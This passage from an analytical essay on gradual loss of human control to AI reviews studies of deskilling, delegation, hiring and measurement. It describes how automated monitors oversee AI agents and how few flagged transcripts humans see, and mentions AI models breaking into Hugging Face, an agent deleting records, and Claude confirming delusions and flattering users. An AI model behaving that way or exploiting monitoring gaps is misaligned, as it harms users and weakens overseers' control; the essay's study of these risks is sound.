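The events of 2026 only partly support this. Anthropic's employees came to rely more on AI during the same months the company was making its repairs. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the newer model was also more capable, which could explain the increase even if safety had not changed.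 Comparing similar organisations that received a repair at different times would provide better evidence, by showing whether each handed over more work soon after its own repair.

OpenAI's new monitoring system is more direct evidence that repairs can hand work to AI. Automated detectors watch the models and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff receive the most serious alerts and are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out danger within 30 minutes. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models".

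Nobody could read 9.2 million records by hand, and Anthropic's human review had already fallen behind in the spring. Its reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. People can still stop a model, but they increasingly depend on other models to tell them when to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic each have good reasons for this, as the city did when it let AI prepare its budgets.

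### Dependence and the next failure

Once the hospitals rely on the system, a failure can cost them more. Suppose the pharmacists who knew how to order medicines retire or forget how, so that a failure now causes weeks of shortages and costs $250 million instead of $30 million. At a 1% chance each year, the expected annual loss is $2.5 million, more than the $2 million the system saves, even though the system fails a tenth as often as the one the hospitals refused. They may not notice, because there is about an 82% chance that they will go twenty years without a failure.

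Experience with ordinary software is evidence that dependence can make a fault more harmful. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries. The mistake would have done far less harm if fewer organisations had installed the product. Many affected organisations had to repair their machines one at a time, which they could do only because they still had people who knew how.

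The AI break-ins of 2026 did much less damage, and they don't show what would happen in a society that relied heavily on AI agents. OpenAI could pause training for 11 days partly because its customers were not using the models it was training. Its work on customer products continued during the August pause. Switching off a model that thousands of businesses use every day would be a much harder decision, even if the model were plainly failing.

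Hugging Face did depend somewhat on AI during its investigation. It used AI to work through more than 17,000 logged events, but the safety filters on commercial models could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. It switched to an open model that it could run on its own machines, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Without a suitable open model, its staff would have had to reconstruct the attack largely by hand.

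## Has gradual reshaping begun?

Hugging Face's staff could have reconstructed the July attack by hand, though slowly, because they still knew how to read the logs without help. Type 2 risk grows when people lose skills like that while being pleased with the tools that replace those skills. Researchers have begun looking for early signs of this in hospitals, laboratories, payroll records and private conversations. In most of their studies, someone benefited immediately, while something else got worse, either more slowly or for other people.

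That pattern is not yet a loss of control, because doctors can lose skills and graduates can fail to find a first job in a country whose people still decide how much AI to use.

### Skills that go unused

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to the science news site Scimex, numerous trials have shown that doctors find more adenomas with it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed when it was off.

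Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then chose at random which examinations would use it. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the drop is quite uncertain.

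The randomisation determined which examinations used AI once the software was in place, not which doctors got it, so the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. Patients' age and sex don't explain the drop, since the raw counts imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%, and the estimate after adjusting for both is 31%. Workload might explain it. If about half of the later examinations used AI, the doctors did around 1,300 examinations in those three months, compared with 795 in the three months before, and hurried doctors probably notice less.

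Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they have used 2,000 times. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous use of AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, Scientific American reports. That sounds more like inattention than lost skill, and it might pass after a few weeks without the software. Switching the software off for a few months and counting again would help distinguish the two. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm that the effect exists.

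If the effect is real, patients may still be better off, depending on how often the software is on. Suppose the detection rate is five percentage points above its old level when AI is on and six points below it when AI is off. A hospital then finds more adenomas than before as long as it uses AI in more than about 55% of examinations. But it also has a reason to use AI in all of them, because an unassisted examination used to be five points worse than an assisted one and is now eleven points worse. A manager who cares only about patients would sensibly respond to the lost skill by relying on the software even more.

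*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic, studied people who were still learning a skill, unlike the experienced doctors, who already had one. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The half with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. In a quiz straight afterwards, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it.

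Because the assistant was assigned at random, this trial is better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study. But it was small and covered only a single short session. Programmers who use a library every day for months might catch up, or might never need what they missed. Surprisingly, the programmers with the assistant saved hardly any time. Since they also learned less, it is harder to call the assistant an improvement even from their own point of view.

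Evidence from classrooms is weaker still. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) includes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they couldn't. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, and students did better on homework than in exams long before chatbots, so the gap doesn't measure how much AI exaggerated what students had learned. The pilot was also too small to show whether students who used AI in different ways learned different amounts.

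### Decisions handed to a chatbot

People can lose a skill without losing power. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think the loss matters when people needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values, or to act on those values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

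The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations. A small model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, mostly according to whether the conversation could have distorted someone's beliefs, judgments or actions. The researchers separately looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or wrote that they regretted following the advice.

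| What the conversation might distort | What counts as severe | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

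The last column includes cases with only moderate potential. In this sample, it covers roughly 720 conversations in which someone seems to have adopted a distorted belief and 270 in which someone took an action that didn't fit their values. These are small shares, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

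The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Conversations with vulnerable users were more likely to have this potential and to show that distortion had occurred. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Some of what the study found may therefore be a danger to people who were already struggling rather than a change in how most people think.

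Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters because developers train their systems partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer and that developers use as a source of reward in training. It sometimes favoured the answer with more potential to disempower, even though its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

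Only some of these cases are Type 2. When Claude tells a frightened user that a government conspiracy against them is real, it gives false information that its developer doesn't want it to give, which is a failure even when the user is grateful. The distorted actions are closer to Type 2. Users asked what to write to a partner, got a fluent message, sent it word for word and came back for the next one. In one group of about 50 cases, Claude drafted or helped write messages as people had asked, and they sent them and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

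High ratings can also have a harmless explanation. Someone who finds it too hard to write to an estranged brother may be right to want help and to be pleased with it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. They also don't compare these conversations with what the same people would have done without Claude, and a friend, a horoscope or an advice column can distort someone's judgment too. Without that comparison, the rates measure how often people rely on Claude in risky ways, not how much worse their judgment has become.

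The measurements are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as severe would still count as agreement. The researchers also saw only single conversations, not what happened in users' lives afterward. If a user regretted a message a week later and never mentioned it to Claude, the regret would not appear in the data, so the researchers think their counts of actual harm are probably too low.

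The share of user-rated conversations with at least moderate potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, mostly after May 2025. The rise may have come from new Claude models released around that time, a change in which users gave feedback, or people's growing trust in AI with personal questions. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### More papers on fewer topics

When scientists use AI, the gains and losses may fall on different people. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, receive almost five times as many citations, and start leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics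 studied and 22% less engagement by scientists with one another's work.

The proposed reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it tend to study the same topics. A scientist who moves from a neglected fish parasite to a well-catalogued family of human proteins gets more papers and a better job. Nobody studies the parasite any more, but that doesn't harm the scientist. As with the 100 firms that delegated, each one gains from a choice whose harm is shared, but here nobody knows whether the shared loss is larger than the private gains.

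Some of the individual advantage surely isn't due to AI, because scientists at rich universities have better computers and more assistants and would publish more than others anyway. The narrowing is modest, at 4.63%, and a shift of that size towards protein research might speed up science if that is where discoveries are easiest to make. The study tracked topics and didn't measure whether any discoveries were missed. Its data also span several eras of AI, so much of the research used specialised data-analysis programs rather than the chatbots and agents behind most current worries about delegation.

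A later study, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), seems at first to point the other way. It links the use of AI in research to papers that are more novel and more often cited, though the result depends on how scientists use it. They appear to do best when they adapt AI to the problems of their own field rather than just importing it as a tool.

Both findings can be true. For example, ten laboratories might each be studying a different disease with old methods when an AI tool appears that needs large sets of patient records, which exist for only four of the diseases. All ten laboratories switch to those four, each studying them in a way nobody has tried before. Every paper is more novel than the laboratory's last one, but the number of diseases under study has fallen from ten to four. A measure that scores papers one at a time will show an improvement, even though none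 of these laboratories is still working to help patients with the other six diseases.

### Fewer first jobs

A similar split between old and young may be appearing in the American job market. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then tracks employment by age.

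Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, they would have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022, instead of 89, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

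The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the whole shortfall equals only about 1% of the sample's jobs.

Employers mostly produced the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, which makes the change hard to notice. A dismissed employee knows who made the decision and may ask why, but an applicant turned down by a firm that hired ten people has no way of knowing that it would otherwise have hired eleven. An employer who needs fewer juniors also saves their salaries immediately, while any shortage of experienced recruits comes later and affects every firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure any such shortage, which would take years to appear.

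The researchers did find a clue about the cause in Anthropic's published data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. Youth employment declined in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the work, but not where they mostly used it as an aid, and workers over 40 did slightly better in the latter. This fits the argument that people's position improves while AI assists them and worsens once it can replace them, but does not prove it, because occupations that are easy to automate may differ in other ways.

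Fortune reports that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in 2025. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, which had begun to rise months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested this and other explanations by comparing only occupations that are similar in the relevant respect. The table shows the estimated change in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

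| What the comparison allows for | Relative change | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | Yes |
| How common remote work is | −15.2 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | Borderline |
| All of these together | −8.0 points | No |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate a lot, while adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, although the measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may suit factories better than offices. Perhaps something other than AI has affected young graduates, such as the after-effects of lost schooling in the pandemic. Or perhaps AI affects graduates more because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of the effect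 of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, 18 points and 9, as the ends of a range.

Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI and junior hiring. Many jobs that people can do at home are also jobs that AI can help with, and firms may find it harder to train beginners when senior staff work from home. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link shrinks considerably after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this method as closely as they could on payroll records and still found the link. They also found it in jobs that nobody can do from home. The results may differ because of the data or because one team defined juniors by role and the other by age. Neither team claims to have isolated the effect of AI.

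The timing raises a further doubt. The most exposed jobs did unusually well for young people early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. The first 13 reversed the earlier boom, leaving about 17 that need another explanation. That remaining decline has lasted more than three years, longer than one would expect from a market returning to normal.

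The effect is also much weaker outside ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the smaller figure included zero. That is close to a failed replication for those two years, but the comparison doesn't cover the two years since. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Other findings are mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. But a study of 25,000 workers in Denmark found no measurable change in wages or working hours despite heavy use of AI, according to The Decoder.

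### What it means for Claude to lead

Employment figures are only an indirect measure of how much work people have handed over to AI. Anthropic has tried to measure this within the company, estimating that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

"Leads" here means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning. This is level four on the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from zero, where AI plays no part, to five, where it works with no human involved. At level three, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area of its research at level five.

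When Claude leads a piece of work, somebody else has usually decided that the work is worth doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its employees' responsibilities grow with experience. Newcomers fix a button that doesn't work, more experienced staff get a goal and design their own approach, and the most senior people decide which problems the team should take on. Level four resembles the middle of that career. By this standard, Anthropic has delegated many decisions about how to do the work but few about which work to do.

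The jump from 1% to 26% may also make the change look more abrupt than it was. In August more than 90% of the work was at level three or above, so most of the work Claude did not lead was probably only one level lower. Suppose an engineer had to correct Claude four times during a typical task in February and once in August. The engineer would see steady improvement, but many tasks would move up a level within a few months.

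Anthropic derived the figure from internal records, including Slack messages, and used AI to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. An index like this could rise just because staff began describing Claude's role differently. However, a simpler measure has also risen. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure also comes from Anthropic, and it doesn't measure the judgment behind the code.

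The definition of level four also depends on what counts as supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens. It blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for closer automated review, of which people receive about 50.

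Human reviewers therefore see around one flagged transcript in 2,000. That may be enough if the rest are harmless, and a person who gave Claude a task will often check the result too. Still, this is less thorough than the word "supervision" suggests. Engineers who approve finished work can catch a bad result, but they see less of how Claude reached a good one, and they would need that knowledge to start doing the work themselves again.

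Outsiders have confirmed part of this. METR estimates that the pace has doubled, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times around that estimate. He adds that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. That would be a real gain from delegation, at least for the company. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company therefore still needs its researchers to do more than approve AI's work.

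Anthropic is a poor guide to how others use AI, because it builds the tool, its staff understand it unusually well, and it has strong reasons to use it. Among its customers, delegation has not risen steadily. Anthropic's report on Claude use between August and November 2025 found that people in ordinary chats were again working with Claude more often than handing it whole tasks. Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, however, mostly hand tasks over. These figures are almost a year old. Business use may matter more than chats for Type 2 risk, since a firm that builds Claude into its software has usually reorganised some work around it.

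### Local losses and lost control

None of these studies followed one group of people through the whole sequence, from an immediate gain to a weakened ability to a decision they could no longer reverse. The doctors in Poland may have become less observant, but their hospitals can still choose whether to use the software. Anthropic has quickly delegated work to AI, but its figures don't show whether its researchers have become worse at research. The findings could be parts of a single process, in which beginners learn less, firms hire fewer of them and AI takes over the work they would have grown into, but that is an inference. The programmers who did badly in the quiz are not the ones employers stopped hiring, and nobody has followed either group into later life.

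The findings would also look much the same if the losses went no further. Pocket calculators probably made people worse at long division, but people went on running their banks and governments. AI could be different because it could also take over the checking and the choosing, though the evidence for this is the thinnest. AI already does most of the checking in Anthropic's monitoring, while the company's researchers still do most of the choosing, as far as outsiders can tell.

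Together, the studies show local losses, some of them disputed, and fast-growing delegation in at least one company that is far from typical. They do not show that any society has lost control of its economy, government or culture. Losing control would mean that people wanted to reverse a change and found they couldn't, and none of the studies describes such an attempt. An employer that wanted to rebuild its junior ranks today would still find experienced staff to teach them and plenty of young people looking for the work.

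## Why is gradual reshaping harder to assess?

The clearest reason to think Type 2 risk is harder to assess than Type 1 is that nobody can switch AI off across a country to see whether people still run the country. A hospital, by comparison, can switch off its AI software to check how well its doctors manage without it. Some Type 1 risks, though, are nearly as hard to assess.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives several reasons why people overlook harm that builds up through everyday use. Such harm has no striking moment that draws attention. Its causes are hard to separate, and measuring it requires first deciding what to measure, for how long and against what starting point. The work is a position paper, so it argues that these obstacles exist without estimating how large they are.

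### No event to count

The company whose agent deleted nine years of records knew by evening that something had gone wrong. One event was enough to show this, because a working system would not have deleted them. A slow loss of influence appears only as a trend, which people have to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in politics and the economy.

Imagine that a country had a reliable yearly index of human influence, and that the index was falling by 1 point a year. Recessions, scandals and survey errors also push each reading up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A statistician fits a straight line through n yearly readings. The standard error of the slope, which describes how far her estimate typically strays from the true rate, is

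3 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

With 10 readings, n(n² − 1)/12 is 82.5, its square root is about 9.1, and the standard error is 0.33 points a year. By the usual 5% standard, she reports a trend if her estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true slope is about 3 standard errors from zero, so she has an 86% chance of reporting it.

| Yearly readings | Fall in the index so far | Standard error of the slope | Chance of detecting the fall |
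|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 points | 2.12 | 8% |
| 5 | 4 points | 0.95 | 18% |
| 7 | 6 points | 0.57 | 42% |
| 9 | 8 points | 0.39 | 73% |
| 10 | 9 points | 0.33 | 86% |

She needs at least ten readings to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, and by then the index has fallen 9 points. If the index fell faster, at 2 points a year, she would need only seven readings, but it would have dropped 12 points by then.

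The example makes two assumptions that lower the number of readings she needs. The first is that she already knows how noisy the index is. If she has to estimate that from the same readings, she needs an eleventh. The second is that each year's noise is independent, whereas a recession can depress an index for years. If half of each year's deviation carried over into the next, she would need about 13 readings. If she followed 20 unrelated indexes with no underlying trend, she should also expect one of them to appear to have one by chance.

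*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up authority. The paper suggests studying the same institutions over many years. These studies would need to begin before anyone was alarmed, because researchers can't go back to collect the early measurements.

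### What the index would measure

No index measures effective human agency, and building one would take more than data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The paper acknowledges that a score depends on the assessment someone chooses, and on value judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

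The scale also doesn't show how the remaining influence is distributed. If everyone in one country lost a fifth of their influence, and in another a fifth of the people lost all of theirs while the rest lost none, a simple average would give both countries 0.8. Most people would find the second case far more alarming.

A low score also doesn't show that the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanence as a separate claim, which requires evidence that people have no realistic way to recover their influence. The best evidence would come from a serious attempt to take a function back from AI, but a country pleased with its AI systems has little reason to try.

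Kulveit and colleagues add that many social systems have no external reference point. An engineer can compare a bridge with the load it has to carry, but nobody has a specification for how well a culture should serve its people. A researcher who wants to measure a culture's decline must therefore first defend a standard.

### Many causes and no untouched society

Even a perfect index of influence, measured ten times, would show only that influence had fallen, not why. An ageing population, a corrupt government or the closure of local newspapers could each have caused the same decline. Economists already face this problem with young workers' jobs. They can count the jobs exactly, but they disagree about whether AI, remote work or the pandemic explains the change.

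Cause and effect can also run in both directions. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who grows more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. By the same reasoning, a ministry that had already stopped listening to the public might be the most eager to buy software that drafts rules without public consultation.

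The usual solution is a comparison group. If the statistician could find a similar country that used no AI, with an index that was equally noisy but otherwise level, she could track the gap between the two indexes. Because the second index would add noise, she would need 12 readings instead of 10.

Finding that country is the hard part. Suppose the best match also delegates work to AI, but more slowly, so that its index falls by half a point a year. The gap then widens by just half a point a year, and she needs 19 readings, by which time the first country has fallen 18 points. A country that refused AI altogether would give a wider gap, but it would probably be unusual in other ways, and its people would still buy goods from automated companies and read news that AI had helped to write.

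Smaller comparisons are much easier to make. A country could introduce an AI system in some towns before others, and a hospital group could do the same with its wards. This can show whether nurses lose a skill, but it may miss what happens once every town has delegated the work to AI. A town that lost its budget analysts could still borrow some from a neighbour that had kept them, so the trial would look reassuring until the neighbour's analysts had gone too.

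### Tests that examine one model at a time

Developers usually test a model by giving it tasks and scoring what it produces. A bank might run 10,000 old loan applications through a lending system and find that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. The score would be the same whether one bank or every bank planned to use the system, yet the number of banks using it is perhaps the most important fact about the system for Type 2 risk.

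Li and colleagues find a similar gap in tests of chatbots. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them. A reviewer who samples single replies will miss this pattern, as will one who runs a test with several turns but scores only the last answer.

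Researchers can study longer periods of use, but the results so far are mixed. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which three weeks with a flattering AI system affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social contacts. In a four-week trial of chatbots, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned made no significant difference. Participants who used the chatbot more did fare worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show that the extra use was responsible.

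Three or four weeks is long for a software test but leaves very little time to observe changes in a society. Simulated users can speed up part of the work by showing whether a system keeps flattering someone over a thousand conversations. They can't show how the flattery affects people. Anthropic could search its old test runs for break-ins, but nobody can run a country through its next decade several times to compare the results.

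### Standards that shift

Most people judge a change by comparing the present with what they remember or regard as normal, and that standard can change. Pauly (1995) named this problem in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Each generation of fisheries scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state, so they measured losses only from that point.

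In the Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

Unlike Quinn's self-torturer, who knew from the start how bad the last setting would be, people whose baseline has shifted may not know that they have lost anything.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive their natural environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction, meaning they expected more of nature or had noticed more decline. If age made no difference, the expected number would be about 32.

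That is good evidence of a difference between generations, but it doesn't quite show a standard shifting over time, because all the studies compared old and young people at a single moment. Older people may misremember the past as better than it was, although most of the studies come from places where the environment was deteriorating. Researchers may also not have published studies that found no difference. Soga and Gaston counted results by direction, not size, so their total doesn't measure how much people forget.

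Applying this to AI is an extrapolation, because the review covers fish, forests and weather, and none of its studies examined influence over institutions. AI also changes faster than generations turn over, so if a country changed over twenty years, most of its adults would remember how it used to work. But the people in an office are replaced sooner. In the city that lost control of its budget, a committee member elected in year eight would never have argued over a single draft, and might think that choosing among three finished budgets was the normal way to govern.

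Old records can correct a shifted baseline. Fisheries have such records because captains and merchants wrote down catches, but few towns have recorded how much say residents had over the budget in a way that allows comparison with today.

A researcher can avoid the problem in theory by choosing a standard at the start and keeping it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this in a model of a person who takes advice from an AI system. Its index of disempowerment is the value the person could have attained alone minus the value they can now expect, both measured against the person's original goals.

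For example, suppose that, judged by her original goals, a woman could have reached 70 on her own but can expect 55 after years of advice. The index is the difference, 15. If the advice has also changed her goals, she might rate her present life at 80 and feel that she has gained. The paper leaves changes in goals to future work. Its index also depends on the 70, which nobody could observe in a real case because it describes a life she did not live.

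### The social media precedent

The spread of social networks was a change of roughly this kind. People joined because they liked the networks, no single post did much harm, and critics later blamed the networks for anxiety, polarisation and declining agreement about facts. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, so researchers have had about twenty years to find out whether the critics were right.

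Researchers have learned a good deal about particular mechanisms. In research that Li and colleagues cite, users who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. This finding is about what people wrote, and they may not have been any angrier. Another study found that well-being rose with social media use for some adolescents, fell for others and barely changed for the rest. An average would hide both those who might be suffering and those who might be benefiting, and even the individual patterns don't establish causation.

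Experiments on social media have found modest and somewhat inconsistent effects. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, economists led by Hunt Allcott paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users became slightly happier and less polarised on political issues, but also knew less about the news. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's owner, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. After three months, the users' political attitudes had not measurably changed.

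Both experiments changed the experience of individuals in a country where social media remained widespread. A person who leaves Facebook for a month still has friends, newspapers and politicians who respond to Facebook. So the results are weak evidence of what the country would be like if the networks had never existed. That is the question that matters for Type 2 risk, and two decades of research have not settled it.

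The precedent fits the claim that gradual change is hard to assess, but researchers would also have struggled to find large effects if the effects were small. Li and colleagues rightly say that the difficulty of detecting accumulated harm is no evidence that the harm is absent, but it doesn't show that the harm exists either. If people treat each uneventful year as a sign of hidden decline, no observation could refute their theory.

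Social media may also be an imperfect guide to chatbots. A feed mostly selects and orders what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes a reply to a person's latest objection and may remember what they said last month. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this strengthens the feedback between system and user. Chatbot conversations are also more private than public posts, so they may be harder for outside researchers to study.

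### What experts believe

Because there is so little to measure, much of the discussion rests on experts' estimates. In an August 2020 survey, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated how probable various scenarios were, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The scenarios included a rapid takeover by a single hostile superintelligence and Christiano's slow drift towards goals that are easy to measure.

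The median estimates for the five named scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, although the rapid takeover had been studied far more than the rest. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Researchers disagreed widely, and at least one gave 70% or more to each scenario. The median researcher rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 6 (complete certainty). None of the named scenarios described a society gradually reshaped by AI that did what people wanted, so a researcher who feared that would have had to put it under "other".

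A much larger survey in 2023 made the two kinds of risk even harder to separate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A researcher who worried only about machines killing everyone and one who worried only about a comfortable loss of control could both have answered 5%.

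Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how that would happen. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replied in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. Her survey does that, but van Erven's complaint is particularly serious for Type 2 risk, because Type 2 differs from Type 1 in its mechanism.

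The answers also depend heavily on who is asked and how they interpret the question. Attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median in the 40% to 60% range on a similar question. In February 2026, 59 people who lead or influence work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their comments suggest that they interpreted the question in different ways. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

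For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks separately. The experts answered anonymously in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, and could revise their ratings after seeing the others' answers. Assuming no new safeguards, they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 18% for the concentration of power and wealth, which is the more structural risk. The uncertainty around each figure is larger than the difference between them, so the experts did not rate the structural risk as clearly smaller.

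But their scale fits some risks better than others. Its "catastrophic" level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm to something intangible such as democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find such thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic change, which could distort the ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but 8th when experts named the three risks that worried them most. The scale may have missed part of what concerned them. The gap may also reflect who answered, since experts rated severity only within their own fields, while the second list came from a wider group.

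Forecasters also find it easiest to work with events that someone can later verify. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The published highlights include no comparable forecast for a gradual loss of human influence.

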